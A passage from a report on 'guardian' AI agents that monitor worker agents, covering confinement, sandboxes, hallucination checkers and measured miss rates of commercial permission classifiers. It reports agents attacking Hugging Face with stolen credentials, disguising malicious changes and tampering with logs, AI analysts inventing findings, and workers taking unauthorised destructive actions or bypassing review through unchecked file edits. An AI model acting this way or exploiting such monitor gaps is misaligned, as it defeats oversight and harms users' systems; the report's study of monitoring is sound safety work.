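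The evidence comes from OpenAI's own evaluation, in which people judged reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further, so access explains only part of the final reviewer's performance. OpenAI also reports the combined effect of reading the repository and running code, so it is unclear how much worse a guardian would perform without permission to run code, which is the riskier of the two.

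A code reviewer can also spend minutes on a pull request, while a guardian that checks tool calls has to answer before the worker can continue. Access is therefore likely to help most when guardians review finished work or a few important actions.

This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that its classifier did worse when given more to read, because a reviewer that searches a repository can look up just the fact it needs.

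OpenAI's reviewer has proved useful in practice, though the figures are little help in estimating how many problems it misses. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Within the company, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. It commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests.

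Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. If people then read the code less carefully, human approval becomes a weaker check even though no setting has changed. OpenAI says that fewer merged changes have needed later bug fixes, which is some evidence that its own teams haven't become less careful to a harmful extent.

### Access to look and power to change

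The code reviewer was more accurate because it could investigate. It did not need permission to change the code, and the developer decided how to respond to its comments. A guardian can likewise have wide access to evidence with little power to act on it.

OpenAI's rule for when a comment is worthwhile also shows why a more powerful guardian needs to be surer of its verdict. Let p be the probability that a warning is correct, S the cost it saves if correct, V the cost of having a person verify it, and F the extra cost of a false alarm. The warning is worth giving when:

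p·S − V − (1 − p)·F > 0

Rearranging gives p > (V + F)/(S + F). Suppose a correct warning saves an hour (S), checking it takes 5 minutes (V), and a false alarm distracts people for another 5 minutes (F). The reviewer should then comment whenever its warning has more than a 10/65, or about 15%, chance of being correct. If it could undo the change automatically, nobody would spend time checking the warning (V = 0), but a wrong reversal might take two hours to repair (F). The threshold would rise to 120/180, or about 67%. A guardian that starts undoing changes but keeps the 15% threshold will therefore undo a lot of good work.

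### Read-only access

Read-only access prevents a guardian from altering records, but not from leaking them. A guardian that can read patient records and send email could leak everything it reads. Microsoft's July guidance makes a similar point about agents connected to email, files, support tickets and code. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent combine data and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole.

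Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines confinement as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. A guardian needs the same restriction. A hospital could come close to this by giving the guardian no network access and accepting only "allow" or "block" from it. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so 720 answers could leak at most 90 bytes to someone who could observe them. That is enough for a password but far too little for a patient database. If the guardian also wrote a rationale for each answer, every rationale could leak a patient's details.

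If the guardian's model runs on another company's servers, the hospital has to send the records there before the guardian can read them. Confinement then depends on that company's controls as well as the hospital's.

### A disposable sandbox

A guardian that needs to run code can do so in a disposable sandbox, a temporary environment that holds a copy of the project and nothing else of value. It runs the tests there, records the result, and discards the copy. The worker wrote the code, and if the guardian ran it on a machine with access to patient records, harmful code could use the guardian's permissions even if the guardian itself did nothing wrong.

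The sandbox limits what the guardian can learn. A test that needs the live patient database will either fail in the sandbox or use invented data that may not reveal the problem. Supplying the real database makes the test more realistic but removes much of the protection. Some actions also can't be fully rehearsed. The guardian can run a delete command on a copy of a repository to see which branches it would remove, but it can't find out whether a supplier is genuine by testing a payment in a copy of the payment system.

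### Short-lived credentials

Entro Security's *Practical Takeaways from the OWASP Securing Agentic Apps Guide* reports that OWASP recommends just-in-time access, which a system grants only when a component needs it, and short-lived credentials. Both reduce the time an attacker has to misuse access, but neither limits what happens during that time. A guardian that makes one call every two seconds could make 300 calls before a ten-minute credential expires.

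Expiry is also less useful for a guardian that runs all day, because it will need new credentials repeatedly. If renewal is automatic, a captured guardian can keep its access indefinitely. Tying each credential to a particular review or incident works better. For example, the guardian could read one patient's record while judging a change to it, then lose access when it returned a verdict.

Microsoft's July guidance recommends giving an agent a minimal baseline role, with extra privileges that end automatically when the task is complete. It also recommends practising for emergencies by disabling an agent's identity and checking that its credentials stop working.

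### Separating judgement from repair

The same guidance recommends separate roles or tools for gathering evidence and fixing problems, with further approval for high-impact actions such as deleting data. A guardian's developers could let one component judge the worker and another make repairs. They would also need to avoid starting the guardian with a copy of the worker's credentials. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a summary of OWASP's entry on identity and privilege abuse, lists this kind of inheritance as a common pattern, in which a manager with many privileges passes its full access to an agent with a narrow job.

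Separating the guardian from the repair agent does little good if the repair agent carries out every instruction it receives. PointGuard AI describes this as the confused deputy problem, in which an agent with few privileges passes valid-looking instructions to one with many privileges. A compromised guardian that cannot edit medication orders might tell the repair agent to edit them.

Microsoft advises that every tool check the caller's role and scope on each call instead of trusting an earlier check. The hospital's repair component could be ordinary code that accepts only requests to restore a medication order to its previous version. Before acting, it would check that the worker had changed the order within the past hour and that nobody had edited it since. A captured guardian could still reverse the worker's correct changes and put a patient back on an old dose, so the code should also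 alert the ward whenever it restores an order.

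## Do guardians reduce hallucination?

Guardians can stop some of a worker's unsupported claims from reaching the user. But the checkers researchers have tested also flag many true claims, and a checker that rewrites what it flags can turn a true claim into a false one. There is much less evidence on whether a narrow guardian itself hallucinates less.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Most guardians against hallucination compare the worker's answer with a source, such as a receipt or a medical guideline. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this design on RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers based on supplied documents, in which people marked the unsupported passages. One answer contained the sentence "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the prison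 term but not the arrest date. The checker handled the sentence in four steps:

1. Ordinary code split the answer into claims. Each claim should state a single fact, but here the code left two together.
2. A model read the claim alongside the source and judged whether the source supported it. The checker converted the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" into a score, P(yes)/(P(yes) + P(no)). This claim scored 0.00.
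3. The checker flagged the claim because its score was below 0.5.
4. It then repaired the answer. Before accepting any new wording, it looked for names, numbers and dates that were missing from the source, and scored the new text as well.

The researchers compared three kinds of repair. Deleting the claim removed the false date but also the true prison term. Replacing the claim with text from the source kept the prison term. Having a smaller model rewrite the claim also kept it, producing "She could face 15 years in prison."

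If the code had split the sentence into two claims, deletion would have kept the prison term too. Smaller units can also help a model correct its own text. In *FactSelfCheck* (2025), telling a model which individual facts were doubtful cut the share of non-factual sentences from 74% to 64%, compared with 70% when the model was told which whole sentences were doubtful.

Some checkers give a verdict on the whole answer instead of repairing it. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe a small checker that flags an answer if it finds, with high confidence, that the source contradicts even one claim. This rule suits medication orders, where one wrong dose can cause harm, but it makes long answers prone to false alarms. If the checker wrongly flags 2% of true claims, independently of one another, an answer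 with ten claims, all true, has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of being flagged.

### How often the flags are right

The false alarm rate in the RAGTruth test was much higher than 2%. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 claims to the human annotations. The checker missed 171 of the 1,206 unsupported claims (14%) and wrongly flagged 1,549 of the other 5,715 (27%), so most of its flags were false alarms. With almost nine claims per answer, even a good answer was likely to contain a flagged claim. The checker edited 147 of the 176 answers that the annotators marked as clean.

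Some of these false alarms may have been correct, because the annotators also missed some hallucinations. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that 676 cases with no marked hallucinations in the original RAGTruth have at least one in a relabelled version.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions from memory and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini check each claim against passages from four European guidelines. They ran the test three times with each of four ways of searching the guidelines, which gave 1,920 checked answers. Instead of relying on existing labels, they then reviewed all 606 flags from the first round of checking, and a practising physician confirmed the ones they counted as hallucinations.

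| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong according to the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| Consistent with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| Based on a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

The researchers checked each answer four times, so many of these flags concern the same claim. Counting every flag as a hallucination would still have roughly doubled the number of errors found.

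The physician also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. From these, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%. They call this a miss rate, but it is a share of the accepted claims, not of the wrong ones. The checker accepted 14,274 claims, so about 450 of them would be wrong, compared with the 284 wrong claims it flagged. By that estimate, it missed about 60% of the wrong claims, with a range of 25% to 77%. Nearly all the accepted claims were right, mainly because GPT-5.4 was usually right before any checking.

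A second model can help find wrong claims that the first one accepted. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4, a stronger model, judge a sample of the claims that the smaller model had accepted against the same passages. The physician found that 3 of the 11 claims on which the models disagreed were wrong, compared with 2 of the 89 on which they agreed, so a hospital with limited staff time could send the disagreements to a person. But GPT-5.4 also rejected 113 of the 235 claims that the smaller model had wrongly flagged, so the two models often made the same mistake.

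### Correction can add errors

The three kinds of repair for a claim flagged by a checker involve a trade-off. Mulakkayala and colleagues applied each kind to 916 answers that another detector had flagged as suspicious. Three models then judged whether each repaired answer still contained a hallucination.

| Repair | Claims kept | Still hallucinated, judged by Qwen | Judged by Llama | Judged by Gemma |
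|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges rank the repairs in the same order, but their estimates of how much each one helps differ widely. They are also bad at identifying clean answers. Of the unrepaired answers that human annotators had marked clean, Qwen labelled 26% as clean and Gemma only 2%. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any of the judges' percentages.

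Deletion has an unfair advantage on this measure because a checker that deleted the entire answer would get a perfect score. But keeping more text isn't always better. In one case the checker replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence from the source calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming", which was faithful but out of place. The researchers did not test which repaired answers people found most useful.

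Rewriting a flagged claim is riskier when the flag is wrong. In the cardiology test, the 606 flags covered 160 distinct claims, of which 59 were real errors and 75 were correct claims that the checker had wrongly flagged. Rewriting fixed 38 of the 59 errors, but it also turned 15 of the 75 correct claims into errors. The rewriting model was instructed to fix a problem that didn't exist. In other cases, it weakened a true claim until the checker no longer flagged it.

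Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error. That figure counts only claims the checker was still flagging when the rewriting stopped, not wrong claims it had accepted. If it had accepted about 450 wrong claims, that would be roughly one for every four answers. The correction loop clearly removed many of the errors it found, but the final answers were probably much less reliable than the 1.7% figure suggests.

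A checker that only marks doubtful claims can waste a reader's time or make a true statement look suspect, but it can't replace the statement with a false one. The case for limiting a guardian's power to repair records also applies to text. At the hospital, a guardian could underline a doubtful dose, show the guideline passage next to it, and leave the decision to the doctor.

Companies already market guardian agents as a way to correct hallucinations. Vectara's *Trusted AI* advertises the company's Hallucination Correction Agent, which it says corrects hallucinations without human help. Deloitte's *Taking a first step* describes guardians that the firm tested in loan operations. For each guardian, designers specify which output it supervises, what it checks for (such as hallucination or completeness) and how it responds. Both firms have a commercial interest in guardian agents, and neither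 gives error rates, so these accounts are useful only as examples of designs.

### Small checkers and large models

Checking every claim in every answer could be expensive, so developers have trained small models to do it. *HalluGuard* (2025) compares several checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a group of human-labelled datasets that test whether a document supports a claim. The scores are balanced accuracy, where random guessing would score 50%.

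| Model | Kind | Average over all datasets | RAGTruth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | Trained to check claims | 77.4 | 84.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | Guard model | 76.5 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | General | 75.9 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | General | 74.0 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General | 70.3 | 73.6 |

The specialised models roughly matched GPT-4o and clearly beat a general model of similar size. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence of how they compare with today's best general models. All five models scored below 60 on ExpertQA, one of the datasets.

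General models may do better with a few worked examples in the prompt. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), adding them raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score across 11 datasets from about 61 to 74, and GPT-4o's from about 84 to 89. Some of what a specialised checker learns in training may therefore just be what the task requires, which a prompt can also convey.

The stronger argument for small checkers is cost. *FaithLens* (2025) reports that its own 8B checker cost $0.10 to run in a comparison where GPT-5.2 cost $15.30 and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, cost $8.80. Because the small checker costs about 1/150 as much as GPT-5.2, a company could use it to check every answer instead of a sample, or run it several times, and might accept somewhat lower accuracy in return.

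Specialised training doesn't always carry over to new material. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 5,000 pairs of examples, one correct and one with a planted error. Both models got better at finding planted errors in new examples from the same collection. On other researchers' tests, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and on records of agents at work.

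### When the source is missing or wrong

A guardian that is given a source only has to judge whether the source supports the claim. This takes good reading comprehension but no expertise in the subject. Without a source, the guardian has to rely on its training or look up the answer. If it was trained on much the same text as the agent it monitors, it may have learned the same error and approve the false claim.

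*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in many languages without giving them sources. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.3%, but gave no verdict on 43.0% of the claims. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy must cover only the claims that received a verdict, which means GPT-4o judged about 42% of all the claims correctly. Newer models have learned more facts, but their training data still can't include a change made yesterday to a company's expense rules.

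Search can partly make up for a missing source. Qiu and colleagues found that web search results helped five models detect planted errors in factual text, generally more than extended reasoning did. The benefit depended on the quality of the results and on how well the model could use them.

Checking can be hard even with a source if the evidence is spread across a long record. Qiu and colleagues also planted errors in records of real agents, such as a misread search result or an invented input to a tool. A checker could find these by comparing the agent's steps with the user's request and the tool results. Half the records in each test set were clean and half were altered, so guessing would score about 50%. The best model reached 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese, compared with about 85% and 84% on factual text. In Chinese, the other 13 models all scored between 45% and 55%. These low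 scores are especially worrying for guardians because a worker that misreads a tool result may then act on it.

A guardian can make these comparisons only if it has access to the source. Claude Code's classifier normally doesn't receive tool results, so it can't detect when the worker misreports one. Catching this kind of hallucination requires a different guardian.

When the source is incomplete or out of date, the checker flags true claims. In the cardiology test, 87 of the 606 flags concerned claims that were correct according to another source or followed a different edition of the guideline. A faulty source can also make the checker accept false claims. If an invoice gives the wrong total and the worker copies it into a summary, the checker accepts the summary because it matches the invoice. A forged receipt would pass in the same way. The checker cannot establish that the source is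 true, so the company needs another check, such as comparing the invoice with the original order.

### Whether a narrow guardian hallucinates less

A guardian that can only answer "allow" or "deny" can't include invented policy clauses in its answers, but it can still base its decisions on them. For example, a guardian at the hospital might deny a nurse's query because it has wrongly concluded that the policy forbids access at weekends. Its output would be one valid word, so nobody would see the imaginary rule, and the mistake would be harder to find than if the guardian had explained its decision.

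*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) describes reasoning errors that a short verdict can hide. The researchers trained a small checker to write out its reasoning before deciding whether a document supported a claim, then sorted its mistakes into categories. In one category, "hallucinated justification", the checker confidently gave reasons that the document did not support. In another, it accepted an unsupported claim because the claim shared words with the document.

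The cardiology checker was narrow in most of the ways that advocates recommend. It judged one claim at a time on a single medical subject, using five retrieved passages, and could answer only "supported", "refuted" or "unverifiable", with a citation and a one-line reason. Still, in 39% of its flags, it rejected a claim that agreed with the guidelines. It found contradictions that did not exist, though it may not have made up any text.

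Developers can catch outright fabrications by requiring the guardian to quote the rule or passage it relies on and having ordinary code check that the quotation exists. The nonexistent weekend rule would fail this check. The check wouldn't catch a guardian misreading a real rule, but a person reviewing the denial could at least see which rule it had used.

None of these studies isolates narrow scope as the cause of lower hallucination. MiniCheck-7B differs from Llama-3.1-8B in its training as well as its job, and GPT-4o differs from both in size. A controlled test would give the same receipts to two guardians that differed only in scope, and count how often each relied on something that wasn't in the receipts. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that narrow guardians hallucinate less is plausible but unproven.

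### METR's AI analysts

An investigation in the summer of 2026 showed in detail how a guardian with a very broad job can go wrong. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let outside investigators examine the records. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

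The investigators asked these AI analysts to do several kinds of work:

- search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with logs, then explain and rate the most important examples;
- trace a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them;
- work out when each action took place, since the transcripts lacked exact times;
- sort messages by purpose and write up the main findings.

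The analysts made several serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent-looking description. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, partly because the attacking agent had approval from the other agents.

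To check the results, the investigators read selected and random parts of the transcripts, adjusted their prompts and sent analysts back to look again. To test the estimated times, they hid known times and had the method predict them. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. Other work was harder to check because the analysts produced well over a thousand pages, often difficult to understand, and the messages made little sense without their context. METR says that the team had to defer substantially to the analysts and might not have noticed if the analysts had lied.

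Some narrower tasks seem to have gone better. An open-ended search for interesting behaviour produced many claims that did not hold up. An early, general search for deception missed a trick in which agents made the log show a different command from the one they had run. Once the investigators knew about the trick, they added a search for transcript tampering, and follow-up work found at least 96 cases. This fits the argument for giving a guardian one specific question, but the investigators could ask it only because they already knew what to look for.

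Errors also occurred on narrow tasks. At an earlier stage, the team tried to find out who wrote 15 messages about the attack and identified the writers of three from the transcripts it then had. OpenAI's more detailed search identified six. A classifier was also so unreliable at distinguishing attempts to fool the test's scoring system from attempts to alter logs that the investigators merged the two categories.

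GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer OpenAI's strongest model. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested newer models on an older set of METR's transcripts. The models detected misbehaviour fairly well, though trying to catch every case still meant more false alarms. But the test measured whether the models gave the right label, and the worst problems METR found were in the written accounts.

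METR estimates the investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, while a checked answer in the cardiology test cost less than two cents. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' mistakes. However, it also believes the team could not have done a similar investigation without AI in the time it had.

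## Do guardians reduce misuse and unintended harm?

A guardian that checks claims can usually compare them with a document. One that judges actions often has no reference that clear, because whether an action is harmful can depend on what the user meant, as with the request to clean up old branches.

How well a guardian works also depends on whether the harm comes from an overeager worker, an outsider or a dishonest user. A guardian that compares each action with the user's request has a reasonable chance of catching the first two, because their actions depart from the request. A dishonest user's request matches the action, so the comparison won't reveal the misuse. Most published error rates concern overeager actions, so they are a poor guide to how well guardians catch dishonest users.

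### Anthropic's first error rates

When it launched auto mode in March, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions:

- 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, which give the false alarm rate;
- 52 real overeager actions, taken from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later;
- 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, for example by sending it to a website, pushing code to an untrusted server or putting a password in a web address, often in disguised form.

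The table shows how the classifier did with only its quick first stage and with both stages.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks that the first stage correctly flagged.

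The 17% figure amounts to about nine misses out of 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out any overeager action that an employee approved and nobody flagged afterwards, and actions that people overlook may well be hard for a guardian to catch too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for a forced push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier applied that approval to the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the prompt, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

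These misses count against the argument that a narrow guardian errs less. Anthropic's classifier recognised the forced push, as a guardian that looked only for destructive git commands presumably would. The classifier had trouble working out what the user had agreed to, and even a narrow guardian would have to read the conversation to do that. Leaks may be easier to catch because more of the evidence is in the command itself. For example, sending a password to an unknown website looks wrong almost regardless of what the user said.

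*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) describes a test for the problem of consent. It has 40 scenarios, each with four contexts that differ in what the user or organisation has authorised, making 160 cases. A guardian that looked only at the operation would give the same verdict in all four contexts, so it could not get them all right.

Sometimes nobody has decided what the worker agent may do. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity academic at Monash University, argues that a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against. He expects many companies to end up checking their agents against a vague, unwritten idea of good behaviour.

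### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a worker takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. With a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate, the guardian catches 83 harmful actions and flags about 400 of the 99,900 acceptable ones. So only about one in six of its flags (83 of 483) is correct.

In general, if h is the share of actions that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

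share of flags that are right = h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f]

The result depends heavily on h, which cannot be inferred from a guardian's error rates. The table keeps both error rates the same and changes only the number of harmful actions.

| Harmful actions in 100,000 | Caught | Missed | Acceptable actions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |
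| 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |

A company that improves its worker will therefore see its guardian's flags get less reliable, even though the guardian hasn't changed.

The first stage alone would catch 93 of the 100 harmful actions but flag about 8,500 acceptable ones, so only about one flag in 92 would be correct. With the second stage added, the guardian would miss 10 more harmful actions but raise about 8,100 fewer false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a flag. If the worker only has to try something else, several thousand false alarms might be tolerable. If a person spends five minutes on each flag, the two-stage guardian creates 40 hours of work, compared with more than 700 for the first stage alone.

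### Compared with human approval

A guardian that misses 17% of harmful actions could still be better than the person it replaces. Anthropic published a direct comparison of auto mode and human reviewers in August, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared it with auto mode's decision on the same command.

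| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands. Having an inattentive person review what a guardian approves may therefore help even less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

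The setting was artificial, and it's hard to tell which way this affected the result. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a bad approval, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose database was at risk. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat. The testers' decline fits the idea that people get tired of prompts, although testers who approved everything quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

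The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a guardian that blocked every command would have beaten both auto mode and the testers. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the test largely avoided the problem of consent that caused most of the misses in March.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and it reports in the same announcement that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. It also compared auto mode with a typical user instead of a careful one. Anthropic said in March that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

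However, few users seem to review that carefully. By August they were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in the March post. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so people evidently do object when a decision seems worth their attention. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and for those users the alternative to auto mode is no review.

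Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only data from users who had agreed to this use. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

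This is closer to what a company wants to know, because it concerns harm that occurred in real work. But the percentages are shares only of flagged sessions. Suppose 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions each include 6 with serious harm. If the safety systems flag 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the auto mode ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work.

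### An 81% miss rate on ambiguous requests

An independent test produced very different results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete old files from cloud storage. They varied how vague each request was, how many targets it covered and how much was at stake. A fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised, based on the ticket number, the owner and the environment named in the request.

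The worker attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unsafe because they affected something outside the authorised set. Auto mode allowed 115 of these, a miss rate of 81%.

| | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
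| File edits, not reviewed | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that never reached the classifier. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in ordinary files inside the project folder. When the worker couldn't find the command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the list instead. Auto mode allows most edits inside the project folder without review because developers can inspect and undo them with git.

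The classifier reviewed 91 of the 142 unsafe actions, or 64%, and missed 70.3% of those, so the formula for a guardian with incomplete coverage gives a total miss rate of 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.703, or 81%. Much of the gap comes from the test's design, since 49 of the 51 unsafe edits came from the cloud storage task. But many real projects also keep files that control servers or data pipelines, where an edit can do as much damage as a command. Codex's default sandbox would also let a worker make the same edits without review.

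The other part of the difference comes from the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and forbidden targets side by side. A request about ticket 4812 might authorise the worker to cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`. The two commands look almost identical, and the classifier doesn't receive the tool results that could show who owns each job.

The classifier blocked 29.7% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and allowed 68.1% of the safe ones. Its balanced accuracy was about 49%, no better than guessing. This is close to Xu's ceiling for a guardian that gets the same input whether or not an action is harmful, although some of these cases did contain useful clues.

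The branch deletions are a good example. Anthropic says auto mode would block the deletion in its own log, where the worker targeted a batch of remote branches. In the test by Ji and colleagues, however, auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unsafe branch actions. It rarely flagged a command that deleted one specific branch belonging to a coworker, but was more likely to flag one that deleted several branches from the server. The classifier seems to have responded more to how drastic a command looked than to whether the user had authorised it. Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern across all four tasks, though they warn that it partly reflects the mix of tasks.

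The classifier flagged cases more readily when the stakes were higher, but it was not much better at distinguishing the ones it should flag from the ones it shouldn't. When the targets were shared or in production, its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

Ji and colleagues also ran the same worker with no permission checks, and it finished 38 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 42 under auto mode. They ran each task only once, so a difference of four could easily be chance. Auto mode seemed to help with restarting services, where safe completions rose from 14 to 19 out of 32, but not with the other tasks. A task that a guardian stops to prevent harm doesn't count as a safe completion, so this measure probably understates the benefit to someone who cares more about safety than about finishing the task.

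The test has weaknesses. A model labelled the actions, although a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. The rule for authorisation was also strict. Under it, some requests about "the stale jobs" authorised only the user's own jobs, though a reasonable colleague might have read them differently. The results come from a single worker model in April, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

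Ji and colleagues say that their 81% miss rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's figure comes from the 52 selected actions, not from production traffic as Ji and colleagues describe it, so neither figure is a miss rate for ordinary use. The rate in ordinary use depends on what share of harmful actions are hard cases. If a quarter resembled those in the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's, the overall miss rate would be 0.25 × 81% + 0.75 × 17%, or 33%.

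### OpenAI's figures for Auto-review

OpenAI's published figures for Auto-review are closer to Anthropic's than to the stress test's. Trębacz and colleagues report four main results, without sample sizes:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox, from OpenAI's internal use | Approved 99.1% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | Missed 9.7% |
| Synthetic prompt injection cases | Missed 0.7% |
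| Harder part of MonitoringBench, a test set of agent runs | Missed 3.9% |

Users had approved the real requests, so the 0.9% that Auto-review denied is roughly a false alarm rate. But people readily approve prompts, so some of the denials were probably correct.

The overeager cases involved unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate is lower than auto mode's 17%, but the two companies used different cases, and synthetic cases may be easier to recognise than real ones.

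The 0.7% figure covers injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues counted every category, including destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8%. They explain that the reviewer rated most of the extra misses as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the rating. That may well be right, but the result then depends on which deletions OpenAI counts as serious.

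The MonitoringBench result uses an easier standard, because a run counts as caught if Auto-review would have denied any action in it. If the reviewer wrongly denies each harmless action with a probability of 0.9%, a harmless run with 50 reviewed actions has about a 36% chance (1 − 0.991⁵⁰) of containing at least one denial. A harmful run could likewise count as caught because the reviewer wrongly denied a harmless action, even if it allowed the harmful one.

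### Outsiders and dishonest users

OpenAI's injection cases are direct evidence about outside manipulation. Anthropic's synthetic leaks are less direct evidence, because they show whether the classifier recognises a leak but not whether it can do so after an outsider has influenced the session.

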